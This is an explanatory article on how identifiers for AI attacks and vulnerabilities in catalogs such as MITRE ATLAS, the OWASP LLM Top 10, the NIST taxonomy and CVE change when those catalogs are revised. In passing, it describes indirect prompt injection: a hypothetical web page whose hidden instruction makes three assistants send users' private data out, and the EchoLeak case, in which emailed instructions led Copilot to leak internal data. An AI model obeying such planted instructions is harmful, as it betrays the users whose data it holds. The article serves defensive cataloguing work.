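# Keeping AI vulnerability and attack identifiers stable when catalogs are revised

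## What AI attack identifiers are for and how they break

An AI attack identifier is a short code for one kind of attack on an AI system, one kind of weakness in it, or one recorded failure. For example, AML.T0051 stands for prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) text that makes it act against its operator's wishes. The code comes from a public catalog maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Several other bodies keep catalogs with their own codes.

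Attack identifiers exist because people describe the same attack in different words. One company might report a hidden instruction in an email and another might report indirect injection, and a program that looks for matching phrases won't connect the two reports. If both reports carry the identifier AML.T0051, anyone can count them together, look up the defences MITRE lists against the attack, and check whether a security product covers it. This works only while the identifier keeps referring to the same attack, and maintainers revise the catalogs often.

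### Identifier, name and definition

A catalog entry has an identifier, a name and a definition. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), for example, AML.T0051 identifies the entry named LLM Prompt Injection. Its definition mainly describes an adversary crafting malicious prompts that cause an LLM to act in unintended ways. MITRE created the entry in October 2023 and last edited it in May 2026. The entry has three narrower entries under it. AML.T0051.000 (Direct) covers prompts that an attacker types as a user, AML.T0051.001 (Indirect) covers prompts that the model picks up from a website or database, and AML.T0051.002 (Triggered) covers prompts set off by a user's action or a system event.

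An entry's code, name and definition can each change while the others stay the same. A table of ATLAS techniques in *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) lists AML.T0024.002 as Extract ML Model. MITRE has since replaced "ML" (machine learning) with "AI" in that name and several others but kept the codes, so a reader of the older table can still find the right entry. Changing a definition is more dangerous than changing a name. If MITRE narrowed AML.T0051 to indirect injections, the code and name would stay the same in every program that stores them. Additions also affect older records. MITRE created the Triggered entry only in November 2025, so an analyst who filed such an attack in 2024 had to call it Direct or Indirect, or use the broader code.

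AML.T0051 is a class identifier, a code for a kind of attack that can happen any number of times. An instance identifier is a code for a single flaw or event. ATLAS contains both. Its entry for phishing with the help of deepfakes, AML.T0052.001, cites ten numbered cases from the AI Incident Database, among them incident 634, an alleged fake video of a chief financial officer that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. What happened at Arup stays the same however anyone later classifies it, so the main risk to an instance identifier is that two people report the same event and it gets two numbers. A class exists only through its definition, so editing the definition can change which attacks the identifier covers.

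### The catalogs

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. It sorts them into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the methods. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks, phones and industrial equipment. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released on 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its section on company networks alone. That release also added techniques that focus on AI, so the two catalogs are no longer as separate as their titles suggest.

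The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications lists the ten most serious security risks in software that relies on language models, coded LLM01 to LLM10 in order of rank. Its publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security practitioners that also publishes a well-known similar list for web applications. The first edition of the LLM list came out in 2023, and OWASP (2026) published the latest on 3 August 2026.

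The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), numbered AI 100-2e2025. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system and by what the attacker wants to violate, such as the system's availability, its integrity or people's privacy. An index at the front assigns codes that begin with NISTAML. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor with an additional index for attacks on agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. The comment period runs until 18 December.

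Two older systems cover software in general. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogs types of weakness, and *SEEK* (2026) lists CWE's four levels, from broad to narrow, as pillars, classes, bases and variants. Under Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a network of authorised organisations assigns a number to each publicly disclosed flaw in a specific product. *VulReaD* (2026) explains that CWE describes the root causes that recur across many of the flaws recorded in CVE.

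AI has two comparable collections of instances, though neither is as complete as CVE. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts contributions on security, ethics and performance problems. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its public site. The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, which collects harms and near-harms involving AI. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents, supported by 5,499 reports.

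| Catalog | Kind of code | Sample identifier | What the sample stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | class | AML.T0051 | LLM prompt injection |
| MITRE ATT&CK | class | T1566 | phishing |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | class | LLM01 | prompt injection |
| NIST AI 100-2e2025 | class | NISTAML.018 | prompt injection |
| CWE | class | CWE-89 | SQL injection, in which user input alters a database command |
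| CVE | instance | CVE-2021-44228 | one flaw in the logging library Log4j |
| AVID | instance | AVID-2025-R0002 | geopolitical bias in one sentiment classifier |
| AI Incident Database | instance | 634 | the alleged Arup deepfake fraud |

### Who stores the codes

The codes are useful because other people copy them. Anyone who writes a detection rule, a pattern that makes security software raise an alarm, can tag it with the technique it catches. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense studied 144 such rules for Windows security logs, and it warns in a summary in CTID's *Blog Posts* that the ATT&CK tags alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. The warning makes sense only because people use the tags to judge what their defences would detect.

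Red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission to test it, also store codes. Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, files each test under an ATT&CK technique, and Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announced a way to see which techniques still have no test. Auditors and reviewers work from the shorter lists. Security teams use the OWASP Top 10 as a checklist for reviews, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. When NIST introduced its index in 2025, Vassilev said that it would allow precise references to attacks and help industry build products that check compliance.

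Crosswalks are tables that map one catalog's entries to another's, so they store codes from both. OWASP maps its 2026 risks to the NIST taxonomy, ATLAS and CWE, and many ATLAS entries carry the code of their ATT&CK counterpart. Researchers also store codes as labels. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which attack techniques a software flaw makes possible. Some of its training labels date from 2021, and ATT&CK has retired or replaced techniques since then. Before using the old labels, the researchers had to convert every code to a single reference version, using the replacement links in MITRE's published data.

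When MITRE revises ATLAS, it cannot update the identifiers in rules on other people's servers or in published papers. For example, the crosswalk by Kiribuchi and colleagues includes AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models. In ATLAS release 2026.07, the list of techniques skips from AML.T0057 to AML.T0059, so a reader who looks for the entry there won't find it.

### How an identifier fails

The examples in this list are invented and come from an imaginary catalog whose codes begin with X.

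- An identifier dangles when it is still in use elsewhere but no longer leads to any entry. A bank's alarm cites X-44, and the catalog's website answers "page not found".
- Its meaning changes when the keeper holds on to the code and the definition comes to cover different cases. X-12 covers all prompt injection in March and only the indirect kind in June, so a fall in reported cases over the summer may be no fall at all.
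- A keeper reuses an identifier by retiring one entry and giving its code to an unrelated one. X-30 means model theft in an audit from 2024 and voice cloning in an audit from 2026.
- Identifiers are duplicates when two or more lead to the same thing. Half of a hospital's analysts file jailbreaks under X-07 and half under X-19, and each total is too low.
- An identifier is too coarse to cite when it lumps together cases that its users need to tell apart. An auditor wants to record that a chatbot obeyed hidden text in an email, and the nearest code is X-01, "input attacks".
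- An identifier is too fine when it draws distinctions that its users cannot apply. X-61 covers hidden text in emails and X-62 hidden text in attachments, and the incident report does not say where the text was.

A dangling identifier is easy to detect, because a simple program can check every stored code against the current catalog and list any that are missing. The same check misses codes that have been reused or whose meaning has changed, because they are still in the catalog. For example, *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI agent more power than its task needs, moved from sixth place to third on the OWASP list in 2026. Sixth place now belongs to unbounded consumption, the risk that users run up uncontrolled computing costs, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. An audit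 that cites LLM06 without a year could therefore refer to either risk.

Crosswalks can fail when only one catalog changes. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS release 2026.07 still links its Defense Evasion tactic to TA0005, the code ATT&CK used for the tactic before the split. ATT&CK no longer has a single Defense Evasion tactic, so the link cannot be an exact match, whatever TA0005 now refers to.

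Duplicates occur within a single catalog as well as between catalogs. The NIST index lists Model Poisoning under NISTAML.011, NISTAML.026 and NISTAML.051 because it files the attack once for each goal or category it serves. Kiribuchi and colleagues object that such overlaps make the taxonomy harder for practitioners to use. The overlap is greater across catalogs. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists direct prompt injection as AITech-1.1. The same attack also falls under AML.T0051.000, NISTAML.018 and LLM01, and the boundary differs slightly from code to code.

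### Why AI catalogs keep changing

Part of the reason is that the attacks are new. Agents can read email, run code and spend money, and an attacker who fools one gains those powers. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a single project with industry partners, which finished a phase with the April 2026 updates, helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. The team also moved ATLAS to monthly releases. By comparison, ATT&CK's section on company networks is many times larger but grew only from 697 active techniques and sub-techniques in version 19.1 to 706 in version 20. Monthly releases get warnings to defenders sooner, but they also give the editors twelve chances a year to change something that other people have already copied.

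Where codes follow a ranking, better evidence can also change the codes by making the ranking more accurate. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the 2026 list, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, said that no earlier edition had checked the community's ranking against a large record of actual incidents.

The vocabulary has not settled either. Chang and colleagues observe that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define even "AI security" and "AI safety" inconsistently. MITRE made a small change when it replaced "ML" with "AI" in its technique names. NIST's draft makes a larger one, replacing the 2025 edition's "AI systems" with "SI systems", for super intelligence, and it carries a new document number, SP 2400-102. NIST planned regular revisions from the start, and its 2025 announcement, as Auburn University relayed it to a mailing list, promised annual updates.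 No single body can settle the terms for everyone. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, cite a count of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk and note that most such taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, which makes it hard for software to follow their revisions.

Catalog editors have to improve a taxonomy while keeping its codes stable for the people who use them, and these obligations conflict. Improving a taxonomy means splitting an entry that turns out to cover two different attacks, merging entries that turn out to be the same attack, and dropping entries nobody needs. Vassilev and colleagues describe NIST's terms as a starting point and not an exhaustive list, which is sensible in a young field. But a bank that tagged its alarms in 2024 wants the tags to mean the same thing in 2027, and a researcher who compares attack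 counts over five years needs the categories to stay the same throughout.

Attack catalogs need both revisions and a record of them. If MITRE had frozen ATLAS in October 2023, AML.T0051 would still mean exactly what it meant then, but defenders would have no separate code for an injection that stays dormant until a user's action or a system event triggers it. If MITRE had rewritten entries freely without recording what replaced what, the researchers who relied on labels from 2021 would have had to read and relabel each flaw by hand.

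## What to put in the identifier itself

The damage a revision does depends partly on what the editors put in the identifier. Many identifiers contain a fact about the entry, such as its rank on a list, its parent category, the year it was assigned or whether a board has approved it. When a revision changes that fact, the editors can either change the identifier, which leaves every copy in other people's rules and records out of date, or keep it, which misleads anyone who reads the old fact in it. An identifier without such facts avoids this problem, but is harder for people to remember and check.

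### Rank in the code

OWASP numbers the entries on its LLM list by rank, so it reassigns the codes with each new ranking. The table shows each risk's code in the three editions published so far. The 2023 codes come from OWASP (2023), the 2025 codes from OWASP's *2025 Top 10 Risk & Mitigations for LLMs and Gen AI Apps*, and the 2026 codes from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a walkthrough of the new edition by the security company Invicti.

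| Risk (with earlier names) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Supply chain | LLM05 | LLM03 | LLM04 |
| Data and model poisoning (2023: training data poisoning) | LLM03 | LLM04 | LLM05 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
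| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | LLM09 | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | none | LLM07 | LLM08 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | none | LLM08 | LLM09 |
| Improper output handling (2023: insecure output handling) | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |
| Insecure plugin design | LLM07 | none | none |
| Model theft | LLM10 | none | none |

Only LLM01 has referred to the same risk in every edition. Seven of the ten codes, LLM03 to LLM08 and LLM10, have referred to a different risk in each one. A company that counts its LLM02 findings each year to see whether its chatbots leak less data could not compare the counts if it used the 2023 list one year and the 2025 list the next. The first count would cover careless handling of a model's output, and the second would cover leaks.

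The rows of the table involve some judgement. Abbasi's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* treats Misinformation as a reworking of Overreliance and Unbounded Consumption as a wider version of denial of service, so each pair shares a row. Model theft has no code of its own after 2023, but Unbounded Consumption now covers part of it, namely attackers who clone a model by querying it without limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

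A code based on rank also depends on how the editors compute the rank. For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined a community vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that the vote counted for three-quarters and the incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection kept the code LLM01 only because of that weighting, since it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened its definition, because other risks had become more urgent.

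OWASP adds the year to its 2025 and 2026 codes, as in LLM02:2025 and LLM02:2026, so someone who always copies the whole code can't confuse the editions. But people drop suffixes. OWASP (2024) itself left the year off LLM04 in the 2025 edition's table of contents, though it included the year in the other nine entries. The 2023 codes never had a suffix, so a bare LLM06 might be a complete code from 2023 or a later code missing its year.

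A record's date isn't enough to tell which edition an identifier comes from, because OWASP released the 2025 edition on 18 November 2024. An auditor who wrote LLM06 that December could have meant sensitive information disclosure from the old list or excessive agency from the new one.

Even when everyone keeps the year suffix, it identifies the edition but doesn't show how codes in different editions relate, such as that LLM07:2025 and LLM08:2026 cover much the same risk. OWASP has in effect issued 30 codes for 12 risks, so tracking a trend across the three editions requires a table like the one above. OWASP was more careful with outside frameworks. A single appendix in the 2026 edition maps its ten risks to nine of them and names the version of each.

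MITRE's CWE Top 25 ranks the most dangerous software weaknesses each year, but each weakness keeps its ordinary CWE number. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another person's browser, rose from second place in 2023 to first in 2024 and was CWE-79 in both years. The rank is in a separate column, so MITRE can change it every year without affecting anyone's records. OWASP could do the same with the LLM list by giving each risk a permanent number.

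### Position in the code

ATT&CK's techniques varied greatly in breadth. Donohue, Nickels and Graeber, writing for the security company Red Canary, contrast DLL Search Order Hijacking, which referred to one narrow behaviour, with Process Injection, which covered many. A team with one alarm for one kind of process injection could easily overestimate its protection. MITRE responded by introducing sub-techniques, which are narrower entries under a technique. In version 7 of ATT&CK, released in July 2020, it cut the techniques for company networks from 266 to 156 and added 272 sub-techniques.

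A sub-technique's code consists of its parent's code, a dot and three more digits. PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool that attackers often use to run commands, used to be a separate technique with the code T1086. When MITRE placed it under Command and Scripting Interpreter, T1059, its code became T1059.001. Attackers' use of PowerShell had not changed, but every team with an alarm tagged T1086 had to replace the tag. The parent changed too. Before 2020, T1059 had covered only the command-line interface, so older alarms with that tag still had a valid code, but it now referred to a broader technique.

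According to the security company Tripwire (2020), some old techniques remained techniques, some became sub-techniques, some merged with others, and MITRE deprecated the rest. Tripwire expected the change to be "a bit painful for most organizations" but worth it in the long run. To ease the change, MITRE ran the new structure as a separate beta site for about three months while the old version stayed official, and it kept the old version online afterwards. This gave people time, but they still had to convert their tags.

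An earlier renumbering removed a different kind of position from the codes, the section a technique belonged to. Until October 2018, MITRE numbered techniques separately in ATT&CK's section on mobile phones and in PRE-ATT&CK, a section on what attackers do before they break in. MITRE then moved all of them to the T-plus-four-digits format. According to MITRE's *Archived Changelog*, it stored each old code in a data field so that software could still match older records. Two years later, MITRE closed PRE-ATT&CK and moved its content into two tactics in the main section, so anyone who had tagged reports with PRE-ATT&CK codes had to update them a second time.

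ATLAS also uses the dotted format. If MITRE decided that triggered prompt injection should be its own technique, the identifier AML.T0051.002 would have to change. Software doesn't need the dot to find an entry's parent. Since 2020, ATT&CK's data files have contained a separate link from each sub-technique to its technique, and MITRE can redirect that link without changing either identifier.

The codes in NIST's index include the attack's category. The digit after the first zero is 1 for attacks on a system's availability, 2 for attacks on its integrity and 5 for attacks through the supply chain. Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, belongs in all three categories, so its three codes end in 011, 026 and 051. An investigator who finds a tampered model often can't tell whether the attacker wanted to disable it or make it give wrong answers, and so can't choose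 between the first two codes. Anyone counting model poisoning cases has to add the totals for all three codes and remove duplicates. If NIST stopped treating model poisoning as a supply-chain attack, it would have to retire a code for an attack that still exists.

The alternative is to give the attack one code and list its categories beside it. ATT&CK treats tactics this way. A technique can serve several tactics, and its code does not include any of them. When MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic, sorting its techniques into the new tactics did not require renumbering them.

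### Status and year in the code

The CVE programme made a similar mistake with status. In the programme's early years, MITRE gave a newly reported flaw a candidate number, such as CAN-2004-0597 for a flaw in the image library libpng. When the programme's editorial board accepted the candidate, the code became CVE-2004-0597. The board's approval added nothing to what was known about the flaw, but it made the code in every earlier advisory out of date, and anyone who searched for the new code would miss documents that used the old one. In October 2005 MITRE changed the prefix of every candidate to CVE and moved the status into the record. The digits stayed the same, so users could repair old references by replacing CAN with CVE.

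AVID has a milder version of the same design. The R in AVID-2025-R0002 marks the entry as a report, while identifiers for vulnerabilities have a V. If AVID's editors concluded that a report described a vulnerability, they would have to issue a second identifier.

The year in a CVE identifier has caused less trouble because it is roughly the year in which someone reserved the number or disclosed the flaw, and no later discovery changes that. Readers can still mistake it for the year the flaw was introduced. The Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228, came from code that the developers had added in 2013.

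The original CVE format allowed only four digits after the year, which limited it to 9,999 flaws a year. As reports grew, MITRE proposed several replacements to the CVE board in 2013, and the board chose to allow as many digits as needed, starting in January 2014. The Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44228, would not have fit the old format.

The change left existing codes intact, but it could break software written for exactly four digits. Such a program might shorten CVE-2021-44228 to CVE-2021-4422, a well-formed code that could refer to a different flaw. ATLAS uses four digits for techniques and three for sub-techniques, which leaves far more room than it needs now. Still, programmers whose software reads ATLAS codes are safer not to assume that these lengths are permanent.

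### Codes without meaning

Medicine dealt with this problem before computer security did. In 1998 James Cimino, a physician and informatics researcher at Columbia University, published "Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century", which lists twelve requirements for the vocabularies that hospitals use to record diagnoses and tests. One is that an identifier should have no meaning of its own. Cimino rejected using a concept's name as its identifier because editors could then never improve the name.

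Cimino's objections to codes that follow a hierarchy were more detailed. Such codes run out of room, since a decimal code has space for only ten entries under each parent. An entry can't move to a new parent without getting a new code, and an entry that belongs under two parents can't have a single code. ATT&CK's three digits after the dot leave space for a thousand sub-techniques, so the first problem matters little there. The second problem happened to PowerShell, and the third applies to NIST's model poisoning. Cimino still wanted each entry's parents recorded, but as a property of the entry that editors can revise.

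CWE numbers come close to this ideal. The number CWE-89 doesn't show whether the entry is broad or narrow, so MITRE can move the entry between levels without changing its number.

Opaque codes make mistakes harder to see. An analyst who types LLM11 will notice that a top ten has no eleventh entry, but one who swaps two digits of T1059 gets T1095, a real ATT&CK technique for network protocols. A program that checks the tag against the catalog will accept it. A check digit, an extra digit computed from the others, can catch such errors. In the common Luhn method, the computer doubles every second digit, starting with the last and moving left. If doubling gives a two-digit number, it adds those two digits together. Then it sums the results and the undoubled digits, and picks the check digit that brings the total to a multiple of ten.

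For 1059, the 9 doubles to 18 and becomes 9, the 5 stays, the 0 doubles to 0, and the 1 stays. The total is 15, so the check digit is 5 and the full code would be T1059-5. The same steps for 1095 give a total of 11 and a check digit of 9, so an analyst who typed T1095-5 would get an error at once. LOINC, a widely used catalog of laboratory tests, uses check digits in its codes, such as 2345-7 for glucose in blood serum or plasma. The CVE board rejected an option with a check digit in 2013, and none of the AI catalogs uses one. A check digit would add a character to every code and protect only people whose software checks it.

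### The UUIDs in ATLAS

The most opaque identifier in common use is the universally unique identifier (UUID), a 128-bit number usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. Anyone can generate one without asking a registry, which matters most where several bodies issue codes. *A UUID URN Namespace* (2023), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, gives this lack of registration as a reason UUIDs are so easy to issue.

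The first digit in the third group of a UUID gives the UUID's version. A version 4 UUID is random, while a version 5 UUID is a hash, a fixed-length value calculated from a piece of text and a namespace, which is itself a UUID. The same text and namespace always produce the same UUID, and changing one letter of the text produces a different one. A version 5 UUID therefore looks opaque but may depend on the sort of fact that editors revise.

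In ATLAS release 2026.07, MITRE gives each entry both its usual code and a UUID. AML.T0000, for example, also has c02f812d-59cc-5366-b1aa-7eb05154b772. The 5 in 5366 marks it as a version 5 UUID, which is made by hashing a name within a namespace. It is harder to establish what text MITRE hashed. In the README of its data repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data* reproduces, MITRE explains that scripts generate the published files, but not how they produce the UUIDs.

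In the release, MITRE gives the same name, ATLAS, and the same description to both the whole catalog and its matrix, the chart that arranges techniques under tactics, but their UUIDs differ. If MITRE had hashed only the name, in a single namespace, the two UUIDs would be identical. So either the hashed text includes something more, such as the entry's code or type, or MITRE uses a separate namespace for each type. The two objects' codes, ATLAS-collection and ATLAS-matrix, would make good input for a hash, though this doesn't prove that MITRE used them.

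The effect of renaming an entry depends on what text MITRE hashes to produce the UUID. If MITRE hashes only the code, the UUID stays the same when the entry is renamed. But it is no more stable than the code, because changing the code would change the UUID too. If the hashed text includes the name, renaming the entry produces a new UUID the next time the scripts run. MITRE could avoid both problems by calculating each UUID only once and storing it.

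MITRE has renamed AML.T0000, AML.T0001 and AML.T0002 in ATLAS. An older copy of ATLAS comes with MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information between organisations, and lists MITRE as its author and MITRE's data as its source. In that copy, AML.T0000 is "Search for Victim's Publicly Available Research Materials", and in release 2026.07 it is "Search Open Technical Databases". The UUIDs also differ between the two versions.

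| Code | UUID in the older MISP copy | UUID in ATLAS 2026.07 |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0000 | 65d21e6b-7abe-4623-8f5c-88011cb362cb | c02f812d-59cc-5366-b1aa-7eb05154b772 |
| AML.T0001 | 8f510e67-2f0c-4642-9811-25c67643363c | 4f36677b-3ba6-5556-9eba-0a2311796803 |
| AML.T0002 | aa17fe8d-62f8-4c4c-b7a2-6858c82dd84b | a8393765-c78b-5bd3-8f92-74579e8f5a9f |

The MISP copy uses random version 4 UUIDs, which can't match the version 5 UUIDs in the newer file. A program that joined the two files by UUID would find no techniques in common. Joining by code matches these three techniques despite their new names. The UUIDs failed here because nobody carried the old ones forward, and using an opaque format doesn't ensure that editors will do so.

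### The case for readable codes

Security analysts type codes into detection rules, put them in reports and say them aloud on calls, which people can't do reliably with 32 hexadecimal digits. ATT&CK's data gives each technique both a short code, which analysts use, and a long identifier that contains a UUID, as the examples in MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview* show. Cimino thought that people had little reason to read codes, because software could show them the name instead. That suits a hospital, where a doctor picks a diagnosis from a menu.

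Putting meaning in an identifier also makes some work easier. Anyone can count the reports on all of T1059's sub-techniques by ignoring whatever follows the dot. LLM01 is easy to remember because it is first on a short list, which is useful because the list is meant to tell busy developers what to worry about.

Readable codes can also make errors easier to spot. In the MISP copy, MITRE's technique Acquire Infrastructure, AML.T0008, has four sub-techniques with the endings .000 to .003, and each should link to its parent's UUID. The first two do, but Domains (.002) and Physical Countermeasures (.003) link to a different UUID. Someone who looked only at the UUIDs would have no reason to suspect an error. The readable codes show that all four entries belong under AML.T0008, so the last two links must be wrong.

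The two sides can be reconciled because the objection to putting meaning in identifiers applies only to facts that editors may revise. Rank, parent and approval all change, but the issuer of a code doesn't. The prefix AML, which marks a code as belonging to ATLAS, prevents mistakes. In ATLAS, AML.TA0005 is the tactic Execution, while TA0005 in ATT&CK was Defense Evasion until the split in April. AML.TA0007 is Defense Evasion in ATLAS, while TA0007 is Discovery in ATT&CK. A few numbers agree, such as AML.TA0009 and TA0009, which both mean Collection, so an analyst who dropped the prefix might not notice the error for some time.

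## Deciding what counts as one entry

A well-designed identifier is little help if two editors disagree about how many identifiers a problem needs. Many merges and splits happen because someone counted flaws before anyone fully understood them. Suppose a researcher reports two ways to make a chatbot leak its user's calendar, and the vendor assigns two identifiers. If its engineers later find that a single error caused both leaks, the vendor has to merge the entries. If it had assigned one identifier and the leaks had turned out to have separate causes, it would have had to split the entry. In both cases, other people may already have copied the original identifiers.

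### How CVE counts flaws

The CVE programme needs consistent counting because many organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign its identifiers. Each CNA may assign them within a stated scope, often its own products. By October 2024 there were 412 CNAs in more than 40 countries (CVE Program, 2024). All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

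A CNA first decides whether a finding is a vulnerability. The programme defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A wrong answer from a chatbot usually has no such effect. CNAs should also not count a bypass of an inherently imperfect filter as a vulnerability, unless the filter is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw.

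The product's supplier usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If it decides a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

The CNA then decides how many identifiers to assign, mainly by checking whether the flaws are "independently fixable". The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software built on the Erlang programming language, takes this to mean that a change in the affected product can fix the flaw without depending on outside factors. Flaws that developers can fix separately should get separate identifiers, while conditions that cause harm only in combination should share one. In the programme's example, a buffer overflow,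 where a program writes past the end of a block of memory, happens only after a number has grown too large for its storage space. If a CNA can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign a single identifier.

When one flaw affects several products, the CNA looks at their code. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share an identifier. If they don't share it, or the CNA can't tell, each should get its own. Another rule covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own identifier. If they can't, one identifier covers all the products. A CNA that is unsure should again assign several, whereas doubt about the fix leads to one identifier.

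### One injection, three products

In a hypothetical case, vendor A sells an email assistant and a document assistant, and vendor B sells a customer service tool. All three run on the same language model, made by a third company. A researcher hides an instruction in a web page. Whenever one of the products reads the page, it sends its user's private data to the researcher's server. The number of identifiers assigned depends on where the CNA locates the fault.

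| Reading of the case | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| The fault is in the model, and the model counts as code that all three products share | 1 |
| There is no secure way to use the model on text from strangers | 1 |
| Vendor A's products share a faulty component that builds their prompts, and vendor B wrote its own | 2 |
| Each product has its own fault, such as permission to send data anywhere | 3 |
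| The CNA can't tell whether the products share the fault | 3 |
| The attack only got past an imperfect filter | 0 |

Zero is hard to defend because private data left the product, but the other counts are all plausible. It is unclear whether a model is "code" under the rules, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, come from training rather than from a programmer. An older edition of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, allowed identifiers for flaws in any "code-based entity" and gave examples from libraries to file formats, but not models. If vendor B had trained the model further on its own data, vendor B's weights would also differ from vendor A's, and it would be even harder to decide whether the products share anything.

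The companies also have reasons to disagree. A vendor that is a CNA and blames the model must give the model's developer the first chance to assign an identifier, if the developer is also a CNA. The developer can reply that the vendors gave the model access to private data and a way to send it out.

Three identifiers would be most useful to customers, because each product needs its own fix and customers need to know whether theirs has been fixed. Each record can also carry the class identifier for indirect prompt injection, AML.T0051.001, so anyone can still find the three flaws together. However, a researcher who counts CVE records to measure how common prompt injection is would find three flaws under one reading and one under another.

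### Flaws that retraining changes

The test of independent fixability suits ordinary software. Developers change a few lines of code and release a new version, and the CNA lists that version as fixed in the record. But developers often make a model resist an injection by training it further on examples of such attacks, which can change a large share of its weights and its responses to many other prompts.

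Before training, nobody knows whether two injections are independently fixable. Training the model to resist one might also stop the other, and the result might differ in the next model. Training also tends to make an attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out. Suppose an injection works 60 times in 100 before training and 3 times in 100 afterwards. The developer may call it fixed, while a researcher who still gets through may call it a new flaw. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may assign a new identifier to the remaining problem or keep the existing one. After four incomplete rounds of training, one CNA could therefore have a single identifier for the problem and another CNA could have five, even though both followed the rules.

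Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that AI attacks don't fit CVE at all. They say weaknesses in AI generally don't depend on the model, so one kind of attack may work on many models. Companies also keep their models and data confidential, which makes it hard for an outsider to reproduce a failure and find its cause. Bieringer and colleagues propose that an independent third party oversee the reporting of AI security incidents. Their argument is strongest for flaws in models themselves, because companies can often find and fix a flaw in an application built on a model much as they would any other flaw.

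### What the CVE Program has decided about AI

CVE Numbering Authorities must not assign or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology involved, such as artificial intelligence or machine learning. This rule does not define which AI failures are vulnerabilities. The CVE Program set up a working group on that question in August 2024. According to the programme's summary of a workshop that October, Erick Galinkin raised the possibility of identifiers for cases in which a language model violates an explicit or implicit security policy.

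The CVE Board, which governs the programme, heard in January 2025 that the group was still drafting a document on the programme's position (CVE Board, 2025). By October the group had a draft playbook for companies that release AI products, covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Board, 2025). In *No CVE, no problem?*, Keller describes the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection that merely evades detection would generally not qualify for an identifier, but one that exposes personal data or hidden functions could.

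Microsoft (2023) had already set a similar rule for its own products, treating the ability to insert text into a prompt as a vulnerability only if the text can substantially change the model's behaviour.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is a well-known case that qualified. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could pick up the email and leak internal data, even if the employee hadn't clicked anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published the identifier in June 2025.

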